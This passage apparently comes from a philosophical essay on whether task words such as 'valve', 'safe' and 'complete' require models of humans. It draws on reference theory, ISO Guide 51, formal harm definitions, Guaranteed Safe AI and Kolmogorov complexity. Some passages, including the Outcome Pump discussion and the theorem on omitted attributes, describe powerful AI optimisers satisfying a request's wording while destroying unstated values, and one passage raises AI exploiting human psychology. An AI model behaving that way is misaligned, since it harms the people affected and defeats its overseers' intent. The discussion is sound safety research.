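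Thomasson concludes that reference works differently for makers and outsiders. Makers cannot all be ignorant of what a *K* is, because their concept helps to determine it, but an outsider might refer to *K*s just by being in contact with some. Hilary Kornblith gave the example of a Martian who knows nothing about doors, finds a doorstop, and names its kind "glug". Kornblith thought "glug" would refer to doorstops. Marconi disagrees. He argues that if the doorstop was an iron block and the Martian next finds a wooden wedge, the Martian has no reason to call it a glug, and an observer would translate "glug" as "heavy block".

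On Thomasson's view, the meaning claim is true of "valve", because a correct account of what makes something a valve includes what its maker was trying to do. But that account may include little about human interests, since an intention to control the flow of a liquid can be described mostly in terms of physics.

Marconi thinks that people's use of artefact words follows the artefact's point, which is richer than its function. Pencils leave marks that are easy to erase, which matters to beings who change their minds and want to save paper. Reading glasses help the eye focus on near objects, but they matter to us largely because we read. An alien could examine a fork for years and conclude that it belonged to a ritual. To learn what forks are for, it would have to study the people who eat with them. This supports the information claim only for a user who has to know the point.

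### What a user of the word has to know

Externalists distinguish what fixes a word's reference from what its user must know. Putnam treats the first as a problem about the community and the second as a problem about individual competence. His standard for competence is low, but a man who points to a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger does not meet it. English speakers must know that tigers typically have stripes. They do not have to know the shape of an elm leaf, although Putnam imagines a tribe that would require its members to tell elms from beeches.

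People can use a word without being able to apply it correctly. Putnam, for example, can talk about elms but can't reliably identify one. A task machine has to identify the things it fetches, so it needs either an expert to consult or some of the expert's knowledge. That knowledge is botany for "elm" and chemistry for "water." Neither has to include why people want elms or water, just as the assistant in Wittgenstein's example could bring slabs without knowing what the builder was building.

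Externalism therefore supports the meaning claim better for some words than for others. The definitions "H₂O" and "inflammation of the joints" do not mention anyone's purposes, although human practice explains why the words have those definitions, which is closer to the origin claim. The definition of "valve", on Thomasson's account, does involve people, and the definition of "safe" probably does too. But even for these words, the makers and experts whose practice fixes the meaning can be outside the machine, which weakens the information claim. The machine that sends its samples to a toxicology laboratory is an extreme case of Putnam's division of labour, and it is exempt from the information claim only as long as it can defer to the laboratory.

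### A machine that sorts valves

Suppose a machine sorts parts in a warehouse where all the valves have a metal body, two openings and a stem that turns. It measures each part and puts everything with that shape into the valve bin. It makes no mistakes, and the only information it stores about valves is a set of dimensions.

Then a duckbill valve arrives, a rubber sleeve with flattened lips that open when liquid pushes from behind and close when it pushes back. It has no stem, so the machine rejects it. The engineer says it is a valve, and the other engineers agree. Until then, nothing in the machine's behaviour showed whether its word meant "valve" or "metal body with two openings and a stem". Marconi would presumably translate the word the second way, as he did "glug". An externalist could say that the machine got the word from the engineers, so the word meant "valve" all along and the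 machine made a mistake.

Whichever description is right, the machine needs a better rule. It could pump water through each part in both directions and check whether the part can stop the flow. The duckbill passes this test, which is still purely physical. So does a garden hose, which stops the flow when someone bends it. A valve that has rusted open fails, although most engineers would call it a broken valve. To get these cases right, the machine needs some information about what the makers intended to produce, even if that is only a part number.

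Other cases are harder because no fact about the object settles them. Marconi says of a new cooking appliance that whether people would call it an oven is "up for grabs" and depends partly on commercial circumstances. The same could be true of a new device for controlling flow. The machine could not work out from measurements of the device what name the sales department would choose, so it would have to ask people or predict their choice.

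An engineer who only wants the flow to stop can avoid most of this dependence on how people use the word "valve." She can write a test for stopping the flow into the task and accept that a hose will occasionally pass it. The resulting term is easier to apply but doesn't mean quite the same thing as "valve." The machine needs information about people mainly if its use of the word has to keep matching theirs as they extend it to new things.

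### Whether language models' words refer

Language models raise the question of inheritance on a much larger scale, because they learn words from text that people have written. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) starts from two cases. In the first, ants crawling in sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the second, Luke, who has read one short and mistaken article, texts the same sentence. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the result, whereas the ants have said nothing. Although Luke's only substantive belief about Peano is false, he still refers to him because he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano.

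A common objection to language models is that they receive only strings of symbols, which cannot by themselves connect to the world. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the strings' histories may be enough to make that connection. They do not claim to have proved that models refer. They leave open whether a model belongs to the speech community in the relevant way, which may require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a text screen. Most people would probably accept that he can refer to Peano, but a sceptic can reply that the example is convincing because Izzy is a person.

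In their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further and drop the requirement of intentions. They propose that a system can denote the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject both accounts. They argue that words need a speaker's intentions to have a meaning, and that language models lack the right kind. In one example, Sita mistakes a cricket bat stuck in a window for the flying animal and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone around her assumes she means the cricket bat. What she said still seems false, so her intention must have helped to fix what "bat" meant. They also cite Saul Kripke's point that borrowing a name requires an intention to borrow it. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark is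 not referring to the emperor.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object to Cappelen and Dever that a model has just one vector, or list of numbers, for "Muhammad", although millions of people have that name. If a famous boxer were the dominant source of that vector, the name would refer to him even when the model was telling another Muhammad his credit score. This objection is weak for current models, which start with the same vectors for the same name but adjust them at each layer of the network according to the surrounding words, so a credit report and a boxing match produce different results. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue more convincingly that effects do not in general represent their causes. A causal chain from the boxer to a vector is not enough to make the vector about him.

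Without appealing to a causal chain, internalists can argue that language models use words meaningfully. On one theory, a word gets its meaning from its role in reasoning, so a system that infers correctly with "and" means *and* by it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electronic AND-gate has the same structure, and that structure alone doesn't determine whether its ones and zeros stand for on and off or for bright and dim. This is a serious problem for a theory that relies only on structure, though it is less clear that it applies to a model whose structure covers millions of words rather than one.

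Much of this debate can stay unresolved without affecting the information claim. Luke shows that a word can refer to something its user knows almost nothing about, so a model could inherit the reference of "safe" without being able to recognise any safe substance. And even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that a model's outputs mean nothing, the model might still predict accurately which substances injure people and how those people will respond. Someone who wants a chemistry system without models of humans has to worry about these predictions, whether or not the system's words refer to anything.

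## What "useful", "safe" and "complete" mean

An engineer who writes a test for whether something stops the flow no longer needs the word "valve". She could also try to replace "useful", "safe" and "complete" in the description of her coolant with conditions that never mention people, and "complete" should be the easiest to replace.

### "Complete"

In 2005 the linguists Christopher Kennedy and Louise McNally divided adjectives by where their standard comes from. The scale for "tall" has no top, so context sets the cut-off, and a tall jockey can be shorter than a short basketball player. The scale for "full" has a top, and a glass is full when the water reaches it, no matter who pours. As a quick test, English speakers say "completely full" but not "completely tall". "Complete" is clearly the same kind of adjective as "full".

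For a synthesis route, the top of the scale is easy to write down. Let $B$ be a list of starting materials, and let the route consist of steps $s_1, \ldots, s_n$. The route to a substance $x$ is complete if $x$ is among the products of $s_n$ and, for every step $i$,

$$\text{in}(s_i) \subseteq B \cup \text{out}(s_1) \cup \ldots \cup \text{out}(s_{i-1})$$

Each step must use only listed materials or products of earlier steps. Half a recipe fails this test, and one can check that without consulting anyone.

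Someone has to choose $B$. If it contains only the chemical elements, the definition doesn't depend on human purposes, but the route will include many steps that suppliers have already carried out in bulk. Programs that plan syntheses work backwards from the target and usually stop at chemicals that someone sells. Sales catalogues list what people have found worth making, so the stopping rule depends slightly on commerce.

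A route also has to work when someone follows it, as a program has to work when it runs. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) split the correctness of a program into two requirements. The program must eventually stop, and if it started in a state that met the precondition, it must not stop in a state that violates the postcondition. For the coolant, the precondition is that the ingredients are on the shelf, and the postcondition is that the flask contains *x*. Someone still has to decide how pure *x* must be and how long the chemist is willing to wait, because the requirement to stop eventually sets no time limit.

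The size of a step depends on the reader. "Purify the product" is one instruction to a professional chemist and perhaps twenty to a beginner. But if the reader is a robot with a fixed list of operations, the list determines what counts as a step. So the meaning claim looks false for "complete". A correct definition needs a catalogue, a list of operations and a few figures, but it doesn't need to mention why anyone wants them.

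### "Useful"

A coolant's function is to carry heat from the engine to the radiator, while the engineer's purpose in using it is to get her trucks through the winter. A function doesn't have to involve anyone's purpose. Hearts pump blood, although nobody designed them to. In 1975 the philosopher Robert Cummins proposed, roughly, that a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. If that capacity is the engine's ability to run, physics determines what a coolant must do at minus 40. It must stay liquid, flow through the pipes and hold enough heat. But an acidic coolant also contributes to the engine's capacity to corrode, and nobody would call it useful for that. "Useful" seems to apply only when somebody wants the capacity.

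How well must the coolant do its job? People say "very useful" but hardly ever "completely useful", so Kennedy and McNally's test puts the word closer to "tall" than to "full". (They do say "completely useless". The scale may therefore have a bottom, and a fluid of any use at all might count as useful, but the engineer is plainly asking for more than that.)

The philosopher Delia Graff Fara analyzes such words in "Shifting Sands" (2000). She argues that a man is tall if he is significantly taller than is normal, and that what counts as significant depends on people's interests. Two men count as equally tall if the difference between them does not matter for present purposes. Suppose one coolant freezes at minus 41 degrees and another at minus 42. If the trucks never operate below minus 40, the engineer can treat the two fluids alike. If her company then opens a mine where the temperature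 drops to minus 41.5, only the second coolant counts as "useful" there, although neither fluid has changed.

One objection is that Mount Everest would have been tall even if there had never been any people. Fara's defenders can reply that we judge a world without people by the interests we have in this one. The objection is less natural for "useful", because it is odd to say that antifreeze would have been useful on a planet where nobody wanted to cool anything. If Fara is right, the meaning claim is true of the general word "useful", but that doesn't make it true of "freezes below minus 45", which the engineer could write instead.

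Engineers can already find out what a product is for without investigating anyone's desires. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for committees that write international standards, defines "intended use" as use that follows the information supplied with the product or, if there is none, "generally understood patterns of usage". A machine could read the manual, but to know the patterns of usage it would have to know what people do.

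### "Safe" in program verification

In the study of computer programs, "safety property" has an exact definition that mentions no people at all. Alpern and Schneider treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such runs. Informally, a safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens. Alpern and Schneider define it like this:

$$\forall \sigma \in S^\omega:\ \sigma \not\models P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \ge 0\ \ \forall \beta \in S^\omega:\ \sigma_i \beta \not\models P$$

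Here $S^\omega$ is the set of infinite runs, $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ states of the run $\sigma$, and $\beta$ is any way of continuing from there. If a run breaks the rule *P*, it has done so by some finite point, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo the violation. "Two processes never use the printer at once" is a safety property, because a log of the run up to the moment when both use it is enough to prove the violation.

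A liveness property, by contrast, requires a "good thing" to happen eventually, so you can't prove a violation from a finite log. "Every spill eventually evaporates" is a liveness property, because a spill that is still there could evaporate later. "Every spill evaporates within a day" is a safety property, because a spill that is still there after a day violates it. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

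The definition requires only that the bad thing happen at an identifiable point. "The driver never gets home" therefore counts as a safety property, with his arrival as the bad thing. Alpern and Schneider doubted that anyone could prove a formal definition of safety correct, because good things and bad things are "not well-defined concepts". Their formula describes only the form of a prohibition, so someone still has to specify what is prohibited.

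### "Safe" in engineering standards

ISO/IEC's guide, whose number is 51, does say what to prohibit. Its definition of safety depends on three others:

- Safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable".
- Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.
- Harm is "injury or damage to the health of people", or damage to property or the environment.
- Tolerable risk is the level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society".

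This definition depends on people both because they can be injured and because society decides how much injury to tolerate. The guide says the tolerable level can also depend on other considerations, including what the product has to do, what is achievable and what it costs. It tells committees to review the level when technology makes a lower one affordable. A coolant could therefore stop being safe because somebody invented a less toxic one, even if the old one poisoned no more people than before.

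This is very different from ordinary usage. People say "completely safe" as they say "completely full", which suggests a scale with a maximum. The guide warns that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, and calls this a misunderstanding.

The reference to society's values dates from at least 1999. ISO/IEC's first edition had defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", and Electropedia's entry for *tolerable risk* (2013), which reproduces the 1999 edition, contains the phrase about current values. The approach is still in use, and IEC's *Guidelines for safety-related risk assessment and risk reduction for collaborative safety system* (2026), on machines and people that work together, supplements Guide 51 rather than replacing it. Another IEC definition adds that intolerable risk "should be defined case by case". Billarand (2022) gives the example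 of the US Environmental Protection Agency, where the acceptable risk to each person from a carcinogen varies with the number of people exposed. Chemistry alone therefore can't determine whether a dose is acceptable, since the same dose of the same molecule could be acceptable in one garage but not in a city's water supply.

Guide 51 also advises committees to avoid the word "safe" where they can and name the objective instead, as in "slip resistant floor-covering" rather than "safe floor-covering". The advice would also suit task languages, since a machine can measure friction.

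### Formal definitions of harm

Two groups published formal definitions of harm in 2022. Both used causal models, which are sets of variables with equations that show how some variables determine others. A program can use such a model to work out what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, give each outcome $o$ a utility $u(o)$ between 0 and 1, and add a default utility $d$. An event $x$ harms a person if two conditions hold:

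1. $u(o) < d$, so the person ends up below the default.
2. For some alternative $x'$ and some better outcome $o'$, the fact that $x$ happened rather than $x'$ caused $o$ rather than $o'$.

The second condition relies on a careful definition of causation. Suppose a man dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball would have killed him. He would have died without the heart attack too, so a simple comparison of the two outcomes implies that it did not harm him. Beckers and colleagues avoid this by imagining that the heart attack never happened while holding fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. The man then survives, so the heart attack counts as the cause of his death.

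The choice of default utility, *d*, can determine whether an act counts as harm, even when the causal structure and the other utilities are the same. In the United States, a waiter can expect a tip, so *d* is the utility of getting one, and a customer who doesn't tip harms him. In much of Europe, nobody expects a tip, so *d* is lower and the customer does no harm. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing *d*. They see this flexibility as an advantage because it shows exactly what people are disagreeing about.

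The result also depends on which alternatives the model includes. In another of their examples, a self-driving car hits a fence and injures its passenger, Bob (utility 0.5), to avoid hitting a stationary car, which would have injured him more (utility 0). If the self-driving car could only hit the fence or do nothing, it harmed Bob but prevented a worse injury. Bob says it could have alerted him, and he would have steered round the obstacle unhurt (utility 1). If the model includes that option and Bob is right about his driving, the car harmed him in a stricter sense, because alerting him would have left him better off.

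Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure how much harm an action did. They compare it with a default action $\bar a$ instead of a default utility. For an action $a$ in context $x$ with outcome $y$, the harm is

$$h(a,x,y) = \int_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a}=y^* \mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\ U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}$$

The expected harm $h$ of an action is the average amount by which the person would have been better off under the default action, counting cases where she would have been worse off as zero. Suppose the default is no treatment, and half of untreated patients die. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Under both treatments 80 per cent survive, but half of those killed by treatment 2 would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1, while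 that of treatment 1 is zero. Richens and colleagues subtract $\lambda h$ from the utility, where $\lambda$ is the weight an agent should give to avoiding harm.

How much harm the coolant causes depends almost entirely on the default action $\bar a$. Suppose a new fluid poisons only people whom the present fluid would have poisoned just as badly. It causes no harm compared with continuing to use the present fluid, but it might cause a good deal compared with leaving the trucks in the garage. Beckers and colleagues object to default actions for a different reason. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a terrible allergic reaction, the formula gives zero harm because the doctor took the default action. This seems wrong. A default utility avoids the problem, though someone still has to choose that utility.

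Under both definitions, people must supply the utilities, the default, the alternatives and $\lambda$, so neither would let a machine work out what harm is from physics alone.

### Poisons and preferences

Not everything in "safe" is a matter of what people want. For a single kind of injury, the engineering definition comes to something like

$$\text{safe}(x) \iff p_x(e) \le \tau$$

where $e$ is the amount of *x* that people take in, $p_x(e)$ is the probability that it injures them, and $\tau$ is the highest probability they will accept. Toxicologists can estimate $p_x(e)$ without asking anyone's opinion. The number would be the same if everybody on Earth decided that liver failure was delightful. It is still a fact about people. As *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) points out, even a perfect model of physics would not tell us whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because that depends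 on facts about human cells that someone has to observe.

A chemistry system that includes $p_x(e)$ has some information about human bodies, but that information alone is not a human model. Information about liver enzymes gives someone who fears a deceptive machine little reason to worry. The threshold $\tau$ does depend on preferences, but a single number contains little information about them.

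"Injury" is harder to define without referring to people's preferences. An anaesthetic gas has the same effect on a surgical patient as on someone driving a truck, but only the patient wants to be unconscious. A machine would need a list of which changes count as injuries and when, and that list could be long. For the coolant it might be short, because hardly anyone wants a coolant to affect them at all.

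### Whether more precision would help

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) argues that definitions of a safe AI system are vague in a way that mathematics alone cannot resolve. It distinguishes three views of vagueness, using the puzzle of how many grains of sand make a heap. On the first view, there is an exact number but we don't know it. On the second, even complete knowledge of the universe would not favour one cut-off over the rest. On the third, a heap is whatever a community agrees to call one, so Romans and Persians could draw the line in different places.

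Dobbe and colleagues connect each view with a way of getting guidance from people. Those who believe in a hidden boundary try to learn it from people's choices. Those who think values have no common measure defend people's right to refuse a system altogether. The third view leads to tests for fair outcomes, which tend to leave the disagreement to designers or users. Dobbe and colleagues think each approach is incomplete without the others, and they want developers to set up channels for the people affected to object.

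The connections are rather loose. Someone can believe that "heap" has an exact boundary without believing that anyone could find it by observing people's behaviour. The paper's distinction between uncertainty and indeterminacy is more useful for task words. If a regulator has set a limit for a vapour but the machine doesn't have it, the machine is uncertain and can look it up. If the molecule is new and nobody has set a limit, the limit is indeterminate and there is nothing to look up. A machine that predicts the limit is then predicting a decision, and may influence it. Someone has to choose the limit before mathematics can express it exactly.

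### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a plan that would depend heavily on such choices. A world model predicts what would happen if an AI system's output took effect. A safety specification states, in the terms of that model, what must not happen. A verifier then proves that the output meets the specification, or gives an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. The AI system can remain a black box. The specification should encode "societal risk criteria", ideally ones that people have agreed on through collective deliberation, which is close to Guide 51's idea of tolerable risk.

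Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways to obtain a specification by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | Where the specification comes from |
|---|---|
| 0 | There is none |
| 1 | Human judges go by their intuitions |
| 2 | A black-box AI interprets a text in ordinary language |
| 3 | People write formal rules for a few tractable properties |
| 4 | People write logical formulas, with neural networks to recognise some human concepts |
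| 5 | An AI writes the parts and people check them all |
| 6 | People write formal rules for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | The specification encodes everything people might want, in all contexts |

Level 7 would be a full description of human interests. Level 3 looks most like a counterexample to the thesis, and it is already routine in some areas. For example, engineers write formal rules that keep a robot from colliding with things. The paper suggests that a specification for automated medical research could limit how dangerous the proposed molecules are, much like the coolant request.

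Broader words cause more difficulties. Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague predicate because people disagree about the borderline cases. A measurable proxy may match people's judgments in normal conditions but fail when a powerful system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Developers could try to learn what people want from data on their behaviour, but even unlimited data from most sources would fit more than one answer.

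The paper also suggests a way to avoid detailed human models. The world model can list the things each person might do, without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier must show that the output is safe whichever of them the person does. This would work well for a mechanic who may or may not wear gloves. But if the list includes drinking several litres of coolant, probably no coolant will pass. Someone has to decide whether to include that action, and they need to know how mechanics behave to decide sensibly.

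Critics doubt that the plan makes the problem any smaller. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world, and he would rather people spent the time studying the threats directly. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, notes that today's drones come with no proof that they cannot cause harm. Such proofs would be worth a lot of money, so he thinks some would already exist if they were remotely practical.

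*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a specification need not capture safety as a whole. Engineers can mark certain states as forbidden for a particular system, or prove only that a simpler backup controller could always recover the system from its current state. Outsiders can also inspect an explicit specification and object to it. The post concedes that the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains better than chatbots or anything else that depends on what individual people do. A commenter asks how anyone would write a specification that stops an AI from exploiting human psychology, one of the dangers the post hopes to address.

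I think both sides are largely right, because they are thinking of different words. It is easy to state a forbidden range of voltages, but not a ban on manipulation. The concession also fits the rest of the evidence on "safe", which shows that the method works best where the specification refers least to people.

The British research agency ARIA has funded similar work through Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple directed. ARIA (2025) announced that the programme would fund mathematical tools instead of specialised AI systems, because general models had improved faster than it expected. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* still lists as an open question how to widen the range of systems for which people can write safety specifications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme now concentrates on tools and cybersecurity, and Dalrymple has become a technical adviser.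 The change doesn't show that harm is impossible to define, but cybersecurity is a convenient field for formal rules because many of them concern memory and passwords, which a program can check without a definition of injury.

Developers of language models mostly use written principles instead. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes training a model on such principles as one of three sources of specifications, alongside translating a request into logic and translating it into a planning language. Its example is Constitutional AI, with a list of 58 principles. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) notes that such specifications can draw on documents as broad as the UN Declaration of Human Rights. This suits a general assistant, but not a chemistry system that is supposed to know little about people.

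### The coolant request in measurable terms

The engineer can follow Guide 51's advice and drop all three words. Her new request might look like this, with figures that are only illustrative:

> Find a liquid *x* and a procedure *r* such that:
>
> - *x* freezes below −45 °C, and at −40 °C its viscosity is below 200 mPa·s and its heat capacity is above 2.5 J/g·K;
> - after 1,000 hours at 90 °C, *x* has swollen a strip of hose rubber by less than 5% and dissolved less than 1 mg of aluminium per cm²;
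> - the single dose of *x* that kills half of a group of rats is above 2,000 mg per kg of body weight, and the flash point of *x* is above 100 °C;
> - *r* uses only chemicals from catalogue *C* and operations from list *L*, ends within 72 hours, and yields *x* at a purity of at least 98%.

No line mentions a person, and a laboratory could check every one of them, although the figures still contain some number of bits about people. To write it, the engineer and others had to make these judgments:

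- how cold the winters get, and whether a five-degree margin is worth paying for
- which parts of the truck matter enough to protect, and how much wear is acceptable
- that death and fire count as harms, while rashes, headaches and bad smells can go unmentioned
- that rats are enough like people to stand in for them
- how poisonous a fluid may be, given who will handle it and what the alternatives are
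- that the request can ignore fish in the river behind the garage
- which suppliers to buy from, what equipment the laboratory has, and how long its staff will wait
- how much impurity the trucks will tolerate

Ordinary antifreeze, a mixture of ethylene glycol, water and a corrosion inhibitor, would probably meet the new request. The procedure would be to buy the ingredients and mix them.

Per kilogram of body weight, though, ethylene glycol can kill a person at about a third of the dose that kills a rat. It also tastes sweet, so children and dogs sometimes drink it. To exclude it, the engineer would need a test based on human kidneys instead of rats, and would also have to know that people leave open bottles on garage floors.

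## How much information a worthwhile task description must contain

The rewritten coolant request is less than 600 characters long, so a computer can store it in about 600 bytes, or 4,800 bits. That figure depends partly on the wording, since "minus forty-five degrees Celsius" uses more characters than "−45 °C" to state the same condition. A useful measure of how much information a task needs should ignore such differences.

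### Description length

The description length of an object *x*, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that prints *x* and stops:

$$K_U(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}$$

Here *U* is the machine that runs the program *p*, and |*p*| is the program's length in bits. A string of a million zeros has a short description, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly doesn't, because a program that prints it must contain more or less the whole record. The first million digits of pi look just as random, but a short program can calculate them. Description length doesn't depend on how long the program takes to run.

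The conditional description length $K(x \mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* when given *y* as input.

Both numbers depend on the machine, but only up to a point. According to the invariance theorem, for any two universal machines *U* and *V* there is a constant *c* such that, for every *x*,

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c$$

The constant is roughly the length of a program that makes one machine simulate the other. It does not depend on *x*, so the choice of machine hardly matters for very long objects, but it can matter a great deal for a single word. On a machine with a complete toxicology table built in, "safe" could have a one-bit description, and the constant would be about as large as the table.

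No program can calculate *K* for every object, so people can only find upper limits by writing programs. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from objects to tasks. It defines the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it. The choice of score matters because a program that is right 90 per cent of the time may be much shorter than a perfect one. The definition takes the scoring rule as given. That rule is easy to write for "solve this sum", but for "find a safe coolant" it would contain most of what was hard to define in the previous section.

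### Short words and shared background

A four-letter word can pick out a very complicated set of substances because its users share a background. The relevant inequality is

$$K(x) \le K(x \mid y) + K(y) + \text{a small term}$$

You can produce *x* by running a program that prints *y*, then a second program that turns *y* into *x*. The small term covers a few bits of bookkeeping, such as marking where the first program ends.

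Suppose an engineer numbers a million molecules and writes a 1 for each safe one and a 0 for each of the rest. If half of them are safe and there is no pattern, the resulting string *x* takes about a million bits to describe. Let *y* be a toxicology database that covers the same molecules. Given *y*, a program of perhaps a few hundred bits can produce *x* by copying one column. The inequality then implies that the database contains nearly a million bits of information, and the word "safe" can be a short description of *x* only because the database supplies that information.

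When a short word picks out a complicated set, whoever applies the word must have access to a *y* that supplies the missing information. This *y* could be inside the machine, in a laboratory that the machine consults, in the head of the person giving the orders, or in the substances themselves. To apply "freezes below −45 °C", a machine can put each sample in a freezer without learning anything about people. (In principle, a short program that simulated the molecules could also work out their freezing points, given enough time.) To apply "safe", the machine needs facts about human bodies and a decision about how much risk to accept. Some mathematical work on natural latents addresses the separate question of whether any observer would end up with the same *y*.

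Employers and lawyers routinely rely on this kind of background. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to a contract between an employer and a worker. An ideal contract would cover every contingency, but real contracts leave gaps, which people fill using a supporting structure outside the document. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI that can replicate the human thinking connecting a contract to this structure. A designer who wants to keep human models out of a machine would have to leave that thinking to someone else.

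### The complexity-of-value argument

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) argues that some requests are safe only if they include an enormous amount of background information. He imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. It doesn't understand English, but it can match a photograph. Its owner, whose mother is trapped in a burning building, holds up her picture and sets the device to favour outcomes in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he forbids explosions, she may instead fall from a window and break her neck.

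The owner also cares about burns, about his mother's state of mind and, to a lesser extent, about the family dog. Each new clause records one more of his judgments, and the request grows into a table of his opinions on every possible course of events. The argument is roughly this:

1. A powerful device will find ways to satisfy a request that the person making it never considered.
2. He cannot predict which of his values he would need to rule them out.
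3. So only a request that includes all his values is safe.
4. A description of all the judgments he would make is finite, but it is not small.

Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". A human rescuer would need only the words "get my mother out", because she already shares most of the speaker's values. In his 2011 paper *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, he argued that people overlook how complex their values are because they search only among options they would find acceptable, so a short English phrase seems to be enough.

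The argument depends mostly on step 1, which Yudkowsky himself limits by exempting genies that aren't very powerful or intelligent. A program that searches a list of molecules and prints a name can give the engineer a bad coolant, but it can't blow up her garage. A program that could order chemicals, hire people and rewrite its own instructions would have many more ways to satisfy the wording of the same request. So how much a request has to include depends on what the machine can do as well as on the task.

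The human genome puts a rough upper limit on the length of a full description of inborn human values. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, which takes 2 bits, so the genome holds about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Purely inherited values must come from the genome, together with the cell and womb in which it acts. The real figure is probably much lower, because most of the genome has no obvious connection with what people want.

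The genome's ceiling of 775 megabytes doesn't apply to values that people learn from experience and culture, such as the custom of tipping waiters or a regulator's limit for a carcinogen. Even 775 megabytes is more than a million times the length of the coolant request, so the request can't contain anything like a full account of human values.

### Shah's argument in bits

Rohin Shah made a related argument in 2019, in reply to Kumar and Garrabrant's post. An AI system could have any of a huge number of behaviours or goals, and each bit of information halves the number that remain. The most useful systems will get the most bits about what people want and interpret them correctly. But a system with a good idea of what people want understands people very well, so it can model them, perhaps only implicitly. Shah concludes that avoiding human models necessarily reduces performance a lot. He compares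 Siri with Samantha, the far more capable assistant in the film *Her*.

An example with invented figures makes it easier to see what the bits are about. Suppose the engineer has a million candidate coolants. Naming one of them takes $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000$ bits, or about 20. She could narrow the list like this:

| Condition | Share that pass | Bits | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid at −40 °C | 1 in 8 | 3.0 | 125,000 |
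| Carries enough heat | 1 in 4 | 2.0 | 31,250 |
| Does not damage hoses or aluminium | 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 3,125 |
| Not too poisonous | 1 in 25 | 4.6 | 125 |
| The laboratory can make it in 72 hours | 1 in 25 | 4.6 | 5 |
| First in alphabetical order | 1 in 5 | 2.3 | 1 |

The first three conditions are about trucks. Only the fourth concerns human bodies, and it supplies less than a quarter of the bits. The fifth reflects the laboratory's equipment and its staff's patience, and the last is about spelling.

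Information that narrows the list is also different from information about the engineer who wrote it. If the list had contained far more poisons, so that only one candidate in a thousand passed the fourth condition, that condition would have supplied 10 bits instead of 4.6, but a reader would have learned hardly anything more about the engineer.

Shah is right that useful systems need many bits, but for a narrow task most of those bits can be about something other than people. His argument is more convincing for a general assistant like Samantha, whose tasks come from every part of her users' lives. He allows that tools with formal specifications might be an exception, though he expects their usefulness to have an upper limit. He also accepts that engineers could probably build systems without human models, but he mainly doubts that anyone would hold back from building more useful ones. He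 and Garrabrant returned to this disagreement in a published conversation in 2021.

### Objectives that leave something out

Even a long request will omit something. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove when such omissions are costly. In their model a person cares about *L* attributes of the world, and gives a robot an objective that mentions only *J* of them, with *J* < *L*. They assume the following:

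- The person's utility *U* is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- The robot can reach only states *s* with $C(s) \le 0$. The function *C* is continuous and also rises with every attribute, so at the limit the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another.
- The robot's objective is continuous and rises with every attribute that it mentions.
- The robot pushes this objective towards its highest possible value.
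- Each attribute *i* has a lowest possible value $b_i$.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the robot's objective ends at its lowest value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the objective includes, and get a higher score.

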